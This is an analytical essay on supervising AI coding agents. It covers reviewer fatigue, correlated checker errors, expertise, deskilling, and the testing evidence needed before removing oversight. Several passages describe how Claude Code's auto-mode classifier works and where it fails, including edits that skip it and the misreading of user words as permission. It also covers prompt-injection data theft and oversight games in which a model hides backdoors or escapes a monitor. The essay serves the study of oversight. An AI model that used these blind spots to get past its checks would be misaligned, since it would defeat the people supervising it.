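Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. They also describe shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. A developer who made the second assumption would miss the silent defects in the programming experiment, because the defective code passed its tests.

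Their remedies include planting known errors in an agent's work and giving supervisors who miss them a break or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

Feedback on missed errors seems to help. Halfway through the programming experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They checked about as often, but chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better. Practice could explain part of the gain, and participants may also have started to suspect that the tasks were meant to trick them.

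### Letting a classifier approve the actions

If people are poor at checking, a machine might do it better. Anthropic has made this argument for auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, explains the mechanism. Auto mode doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits to files inside the project. A classifier, another Claude model with instructions about what to block, checks the rest. Its fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a slower one reasons about it and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another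 way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

Auto mode therefore replaces approval of individual actions but not review of the finished work. A tax fix that charges the wrong amount is an edit inside the project, so it would go through without reaching the classifier. The classifier should, however, block an attempt to skip review and release the fix to customers.

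The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

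The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some direct evidence that reviewers tire in roughly the way Turan's simulation assumed. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

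The 13.6% probably understates how well a developer would protect her own company's systems, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Still, records from ordinary use suggest that people read permission prompts less closely than other requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and one plan is easier to consider carefully than dozens of commands.

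The share of harmful actions that auto mode misses depends on the test:

| What the test used | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, tested on the earlier version | Anthropic | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, tested on the earlier version | Anthropic | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, with testers from a vendor | 11% missed |
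| Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |
| 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | No attack succeeded |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday work because it comes from actions Claude had really tried to take. But there were only 52 of these actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

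False alarms occurred on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would trigger about two, and it would usually need one more attempt after each.

The perfect result from Trajectory Labs is due mostly to the models rather than to auto mode. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Only 0.09% of them succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost none left to stop.

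Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An outside test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios in managing software and servers. Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. The 81% should not be read as an estimate of ordinary performance, because ambiguous cases are harder than clearly dangerous commands and the account is second-hand. But it suggests that the 89% applies mainly to dangers that are easy to recognise.

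Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026), and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package with instructions to download some files before running the tests, where the download tool secretly steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, because each command looks like a normal part of the job. He is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

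Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In its engineering post, it calls the change to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. But auto mode is safer than an inattentive supervisor, and the tester study suggests that most people become inattentive when asked to approve a long series of commands.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

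A second check helps most when it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose an agent produces 100 wrong tax fixes, and a reviewer built on the same model checks them. In 40 of them, the agent misread the rule about which goods are taxable, and the reviewer misses the error because it misreads the rule the same way. It catches 90% of the other 60, or 54 of the 100.

A developer who had tested this reviewer on ordinary planted bugs would have expected it to catch 90 of the 100 errors, not 54. Running it again wouldn't help much. Five independent reviewers that each found 90% of errors would together miss one in 100,000, but five copies of this one would still miss at least 40 in 100. A person who found only half of each kind of error would help far more than another copy, because she could find errors that every copy misses. She would catch 23 of the 46 errors left after the first check,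 while another copy would catch at most six.

A reviewer's overall accuracy can also be misleading. If 98% of fixes are right, a reviewer that approves every fix is 98% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones.

Anthropic's tester study shows that people and classifiers, too, can miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode failed to block 116 of these commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Having these testers review the commands that auto mode let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both.

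*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude repeatedly missed a bug when reviewing code written by a model from the same family. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, on every run, but did less well on bugs that take knowledge of the subject to recognise. The bug it repeatedly missed was in a function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, Claude questioned how the data were sorted but declared the code correct.

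The researchers then gave five bugs of this kind to four models from three families. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the family. A reviewer from another developer may therefore help catch some errors, but the study covers too few bugs to show how much.

Comparisons between AI reviewers are often weaker than they look because repeated attempts on the same case tend to turn out alike. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tried four ways of reviewing code on eight test cases, three times each. One found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. If all the attempts were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. After correcting for the similarity between repeated attempts, Kwon found no reliable difference between any of the four. Settling the question would take 12 to 25 different cases rather than more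 repetitions.

An AI reviewer is more useful if it works from information the agent didn't use. For the tax fix, the shop's accountant could work out the correct tax on 50 varied orders without looking at the code, and a simple program could compare her figures with what the new version charges. The comparison would expose a misread tax rule even if every copy of the model had misread it the same way, provided the orders included goods affected by the mistake.

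## Does supervising AI take more skill or less with each model generation?

The shop's accountant can catch a misread tax rule by working out the tax on 50 orders, even if she can't program. A developer who knows little about tax might read every line of the new code and miss the mistake. After a model upgrade, the shop might need a supervisor with less expertise, more expertise, or expertise in something different.

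### Two measures that can disagree

One way to measure how much skill supervision takes is to compare how often novices and experts get a good result with the same model on the same kind of task. A wider gap means expertise matters more. Another way is to set the required quality and find the least expert supervisor who reaches it.

Suppose the shop needs 95% of its fixes to be right once a supervisor has finished with them. The figures below are invented.

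| | Novice | Intermediate | Expert | Gap | Least expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, small fixes | 80% | 90% | 95% | 15 points | Expert |
| New model, small fixes | 93% | 96% | 98% | 5 points | Intermediate |
| New model, large fixes | 60% | 85% | 95% | 35 points | Expert |

On small fixes, supervision takes less skill after the upgrade by both measures. If the shop responds by delegating larger fixes, it needs an expert again, and putting a novice in charge does far more harm than it did before. Supervision therefore seems to be getting easier if we compare the two models on small fixes, but harder if we compare the work the shop delegated before and after the upgrade.

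The two measures can also give different results for the same upgrade. If the new model had added five points for everyone on small fixes, the gap between novices and experts would still be 15 points, but an intermediate supervisor would now reach 95%.

### 400,000 sessions with Claude Code

The largest study of expertise and agents is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, excluding automated use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent.

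A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating covers only expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong.

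The model also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. For a "verified success", the transcript had to contain hard evidence of this, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic then compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
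|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Rates of verified success are low mainly because many sessions left no hard evidence either way. Most of the benefit of expertise came in going from novice to intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. A working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most of what people ask Claude Code to do.

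"Trouble" means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic notes that experts ran into trouble less often, and probably on harder problems, since the average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest expertise level to the highest. The comparison already adjusts for value, but if experts' problems were also harder in ways that value doesn't capture, their expertise helped more than the table shows.

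In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert.

Much of that difference comes from what people were working on. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. Over four steps, that comes to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

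### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

A background in software made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

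The five-point gap between software workers and others stayed the same over the seven months, while success rose in both groups. This is the study's only reported trend in how much a user's background matters, and it fits several accounts of how the skill required changed. The stable gap means that coding experience helped as much in April as in October, but because success rose overall, users may have needed less of it to reach a given success rate.

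The work also changed, with the estimated value of the average session rising by 27% and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19%. People did more data analysis and writing, and ran more software. Better models may have made coding experience less important on the old tasks while the new tasks made it more important, leaving the gap unchanged. Both effects may also have been small.

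The trend concerns occupation, but Anthropic's main finding is that knowledge of the subject matters more than occupation. Showing whether that knowledge is becoming more or less important would require the gap between novices and experts for each model, and the study's main text pools all seven months and models into one set of rates. Anthropic does say that if expertise starts to make less difference, this would suggest models are beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring.

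The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because expertise and success are both rated from the same transcript. Asking Claude to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success. A user may also look more expert because the session is going well and Claude has little to correct. Partial success doesn't require hard evidence, so those figures are less affected by the first problem. By that measure, novices still failed in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% or 9% for more experienced users.

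The opposite problem is more serious for supervision. If a user accepts a tax fix that passes its tests but overcharges some customers, the transcript looks like a success. Novices are the least likely to notice such an error, so their success rate could be inflated the most. Dissanayake and colleagues counted hidden errors directly and found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. That gap is much wider than any in Anthropic's rates of partial success, although it is based on 13 people. A user may need only modest expertise to get an agent to finish a job, even when checking the work takes a lot.

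### Better models help weaker workers more

The case that supervising AI takes less skill with each model generation is strongest when the task stays the same and only the model changes. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models of different sizes or with no model. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised the translators' speed by 12.3% and their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Gains were four times larger for lower-skilled translators, so stronger models helped them catch up.

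This is close to the measurement Anthropic's study lacks, because it relates the benefit of a better model to the user's skill. But a translator revising a short text can read all of it, while someone supervising an agent that has changed 40 files can't read everything. The participants were also all professionals, and the models are now old.

An experiment with a coding agent supports the same conclusion. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Everyone took a quiz on web programming before starting.

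Chatbot users who did better on the quiz built better games. For agent users, quiz scores made no detectable difference, and novices' games were as accurate as experts'. The agent seems to have removed the need for coding skill on this task.

However, the students had a complete list of requirements, and they could check most of them by playing the game. Nearly all the agent users also scored highly, which left the experts little room to do better. Expertise will look unimportant on any task that the agent can nearly finish alone. The experiment didn't include any tasks on which the agent often fails, which are the ones that still need a supervisor.

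### When the overseer falls behind

The case that supervising AI takes more skill with each generation depends on what happens when a system is much more capable than its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using language models in both roles. "Scalable oversight" is the idea that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones.

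In each of the four games, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving or escaping it. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Mafia, villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters arguing for opposite answers. In Wargames, a monitoring system tries to keep another AI system from escaping a fictional company.

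The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, like those of chess players, one for each role:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Here *H* is the Houdini's rating and *G* is the Guard's. The Guard wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its position in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. The results differed greatly between games. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped Houdinis much more than Guards. In Debate and Wargames, it helped Guards but barely helped Houdinis. In Mafia, it helped both, but Guards somewhat more.

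Guards could therefore keep up in three of the four games when new models fill both roles, as when one AI system reviews another's code. A human supervisor doesn't improve each time a company releases a model. If her work resembles Backdoor Code, she falls further behind with each generation unless she learns more or gets better tools, but she may fall behind much less if it resembles Debate.

The paper estimates that, at a general capability gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time. Success rates would generally fall as the gap grew. These estimates already assume the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

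They are also extrapolations from fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games the researchers ran, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards. The researchers found that stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their flawed programs worked. Among programs that worked, those from strong Houdinis were no more likely to fool the Guards than those from weak ones. This is some evidence against the idea that errors become subtler as models improve, at least for 2025 models and short programs.

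The experiments also involved no people, and the Houdinis were trying to deceive, whereas most of an agent's errors are unintentional. Developers have since deployed AI overseers, such as the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic has reported the share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses, but not how that share changes as the agent becomes more capable than the classifier.

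Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a test. Each worked with one of 13 models or with none. Using a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by 8%.

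Newer models made people faster, but the quality of the work people produced with their help stayed at the same level. Meanwhile, the work that the models produced alone got steadily better as developers used more computing power to train them.

Merali thinks people stopped once the work seemed good enough, which would mean they were limited by effort rather than skill. But a grade of 5 doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30, and the average grade was below 4, so many had a reason to keep improving their work. They may have been unable to tell a better draft from a worse one, or may have edited good drafts into mediocre ones. In either case, getting the full benefit of a newer model would take more skill than these professionals had. The result may not apply to agents, because the participants used a chat window, or to every profession, because translators' grades rose with better models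 in Merali's earlier experiment.

### Different knowledge

If agents do most of the execution and people do most of the planning, supervisors may need different skills rather than more or less skill. Anthropic's figures on occupation support this, since an accountant who could not have written a script in 2024 can now direct an agent to write one.

To test whether programming knowledge still matters, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, asked 100 students to build small web applications with the code hidden. The students described the application to an agent, tried out the result and asked for changes. Working this way without reading the code is called "vibe coding". The students also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

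Knowledge of computer science still predicted who built the better applications, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for writing skill. These correlations correspond to about 15% and 8% of the variation between students, though the two shares overlap. When the researchers analyzed both skills together, computer science accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation as writing did. It remained a significant predictor after they adjusted for general reasoning, so differences in reasoning ability don't fully explain the link.

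This seems to conflict with the small gap between software workers and others in Anthropic's data. One explanation is that the students' tasks were about software. Someone who has studied how programs work can describe precisely how a web application should respond to a click, just as an accountant can describe how accounts should reconcile. Anthropic's users mostly brought their own problems, so many of those outside software probably worked on subjects they knew well. They might have done much worse if asked to fix a database.

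The students' work on the web game shows why finishing a task is different from being able to supervise it. After the students finished the game, Balepur and colleagues asked each of them 12 questions about their code, such as what a function did and how the site would behave if one line changed. The agent users scored much lower than the chatbot users. Their understanding, unlike the quality of the game, depended heavily on how much web programming they knew beforehand.

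Students then had to extend their game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. The agent users started with better code but knew less about it, so overall they did about as well as the other students. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Reading the agent's changes helped less than one might expect. The seven students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, and the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt scored 62%. But the first group had known more to begin with, and still scored below the average chatbot user. If writing code teaches people things that reviewing doesn't, a supervisor who has only reviewed code will lack some of the knowledge needed to review it.

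### Whether people lose skills they already have

The skill needed to supervise AI is different from the skill reviewers have. Suppose the shop keeps its original agent, which gets 2% of fixes wrong, but its reviewer gets out of practice and catches 60% of wrong fixes instead of 75%. Expected harm rises from $50 to $80 per fix. To bring it back to $50, the shop would need a model that gets only 1.25% of fixes wrong. A better model can therefore make up for some lost skill, as long as models improve faster than reviewers' skills decline.

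The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, makes an argument like Bainbridge's, that people who oversee AI lose the skills they no longer practise. It asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts will lose the ability to notice that a clause is missing. It offers no new data on how fast this happens.

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse after using such a system. That 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced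 it with those done without AI in the three months after.

The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. However, nobody randomly assigned the doctors or patients, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months on either side is also too short to rule out a seasonal difference.

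A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI system, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

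| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before they started. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly either.

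The Norwegian study could have missed a small loss, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. But a lasting loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, looks unlikely. The Norwegian confidence intervals include falls of at most 24% for experienced doctors and 21% for the others. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

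Pedersen and colleagues suggest a reason the results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they were tested on others, so they may have come to rely on it and looked less carefully without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and may have gone back to their old habits. If that is right, the loss is temporary, but it would still matter to a developer who uses an agent all day and has to review a change herself when the agent is unavailable. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors had little to lose, because the system had never improved their results.

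Neither study provides much evidence about how quickly a programmer's skill fades. A doctor with an AI system still performs the whole examination and gets a hint about where to look. A developer who delegates a tax fix may write no code, so she loses much more practice.

### Whether people acquire the skills in the first place

The danger may be greater for people who haven't yet learned the work. Balepur and colleagues cite earlier research, including an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), as evidence that AI tools built to complete tasks make it harder for people to learn new skills. Future supervisors, unlike most of today's, will have learned to program with agents.

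In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI system for help, then alone again. When help was easier to get, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some of this difference may arise because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, though the first round measured each person's starting skill. The experiment covered only short-term learning. The paper links the weaker learning to help that replaces a person's own reasoning, which suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how often.

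A longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It linked records from the site, which doesn't enforce any ban on AI, to the entrants of two international competitions that ban AI and watch contestants in person. Two programmers can submit equally good solutions with AI help even if only one of them is learning from it. The records are consistent with the supervised competitions admitting people who use AI alongside practice and screening out those who use it instead of practising. They don't establish this, because nobody observed how each person used AI.

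For an employer, good work done with an agent is therefore weak evidence that someone could catch the agent's mistakes. In the web game experiment, a manager who saw only the finished games could not have told the novices who used an agent from the experts. The novices did worse on questions about their own code, but not detectably worse when they had to extend it without the agent.

AI companies' large usage records can't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are learning new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups over short periods. The paper therefore doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Anthropic's data have the same limitation. Experts in the data do better than novices, but the transcripts don't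 show how many of those experts learned their subject before agents existed, or whether the novices are becoming experts.

The skill available for a task can also fall without anyone becoming less skilled. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that many were using Claude to work outside their main field. Its security team used Claude to analyse unfamiliar code, and safety researchers used it to visualise their data. These experts are novices at some of the work they now supervise. On Anthropic's scale, moving from intermediate to novice matters far more than moving from expert to intermediate, so the company would gain most by having someone with a working knowledge of the subject review the result.

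The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. It also recommends that organisations check whether supervisors can really overrule a system. Practising takes time that the agent was supposed to save, and the Norwegian results suggest that some skills may survive with little practice. But some practice can double as a check on the agent. If the shop's accountant works out the tax on a few orders each week before she sees the agent's figures, she stays familiar with the rules and tests the software.

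## How much evidence would justify removing the supervisor, and does it carry over to the next model?

If the accountant finds no mistakes in her weekly checks for a few months, the shop will start to ask whether it still needs to check the agent's tax fixes. The answer depends on how many fixes she checked, whether she would have noticed an error, and whether the agent still runs on the same model.

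### How many clean results are enough

Suppose an agent gets each task wrong with probability *p*, and an error on one task makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is about 5%. An agent that produces 300 clean results therefore either has an error rate below 1% or has had the kind of luck that comes at most one time in 20. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on its error rate. After *n* clean results,

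95% upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

The shop can bear $100 of expected harm per task, so the evidence it needs depends on how much damage an error does:

| Kind of change | Damage per error | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean results needed | Time at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt label | $200 | 50% | 5 | Less than a day |
| Tax fix | $10,000 | 1% | About 300 | 6 days |
| Change to stored orders | $100,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 60 days |
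| Card-payment code | $1 million | 0.01% | About 30,000 | 600 days |

New models arrive on a similar timescale. Models that led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index did so for a median of about seven weeks. In that time, at 50 tasks a day, the shop could collect 2,450 results, which would put the upper bound at about 0.12% if all were clean. At ten a day, the bound would be 0.6%. However, the shop can keep using a model after a rival overtakes it, and its count starts again only when it switches.

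A good agent could also easily fail this requirement. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit for tax fixes, would complete 300 tasks without an error only 22% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time. The shop could allow one error in the trial, but it would then need about 470 tasks instead of 300.

### What breaks the formula

The formula requires a count of all errors, but the shop can count only those somebody noticed. If the reviewer catches three-quarters of wrong fixes, she needs about 400 apparently clean results to show an error rate below 1%. If she catches 39%, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did with silent defects, she needs about 770. So the shop also has to measure her detection rate, for example by planting errors. It should also wait before counting a fix as clean, because some errors are discovered only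 when a customer complains.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the 300 fixes fall into 20 kinds, such as rounding, refunds and time zones, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each kind. Fifteen clean results on rounding then provide no more evidence than one. The 300 results count as only 20 independent ones, so the upper bound is about 14% instead of 1%.

An agent's record also becomes less relevant when its work changes. Three hundred clean fixes to sales tax are weak evidence that it can handle import duty. People tend to give an agent harder work once it has done well, so its record often comes from easier work than it now does.

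Finally, the shop can fool itself by restarting the count after every error. An agent that gets 1.5% of tasks wrong will eventually produce 300 correct results in a row, after about 6,100 tasks on average. Restarting makes sense if the developer has changed something to prevent the error, such as the agent's instructions, but then she needs evidence that the change worked and didn't make the agent worse at other tasks.

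### Why testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem when they began to put software in charge of aircraft, trains and power plants. In the best-known account, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could show that complex software meets targets such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

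Their argument starts with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If failures strike at random at a constant rate, then

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of getting through another *t*₀ hours is therefore 50%. To have even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, a system would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. The same calculation works for tasks. After 300 tax fixes without an error, the shop has a 50% chance of an error in the next 300 and a 9% chance of completing 3,000 more without one. This is consistent with the 3/*n* formula, because the shop can be fairly sure that the error rate is below 1% and still expect an error soon.

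An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An agent's first 300 tasks will similarly expose its common mistakes but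 few of its rare ones.

Adding a second agent to check the first would shorten testing only if the two agents' failures were unrelated. Suppose the first agent gets one card-payment change in 100 wrong and the second misses one error in 100. If those failures were unrelated, one change in 10,000 would go wrong, and the shop could establish each agent's rate with about 300 trials instead of 30,000. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. To find out how often the two agents fail together, the shop would still have to watch the pair handle about 30,000 changes.

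Unsupervised work is still possible. Running three hundred trials is practical, and five are enough for a spelling fix. When one error would cost millions, testing can't provide enough evidence, so the company using the system has to reduce the damage an error can do.

### How driverless cars lost their drivers

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human death rate) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

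That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If driverless cars killed 20% fewer people than human drivers, a trial would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, about two months of driving, would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. They recommended pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

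Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has covered roughly the distance needed in the easiest case, where no one dies. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Its figures imply roughly 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. But there has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. If that death counts regardless of fault, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The evidence is therefore strong on injuries but still incomplete on deaths.

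An independent study supports the main result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They counted 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, where the human rate would have produced about 200. Robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents, 22% met that test. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to new cities or other companies, and that having fewer crashes than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, doesn't make a car safe.

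This record could not have justified removing the driver, because Waymo built it up afterward. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its system is ready. The system goes through a formal safety review before deployment. In new cities, Waymo first offers rides without a specialist behind the wheel only to employees, then opens the service to the public.

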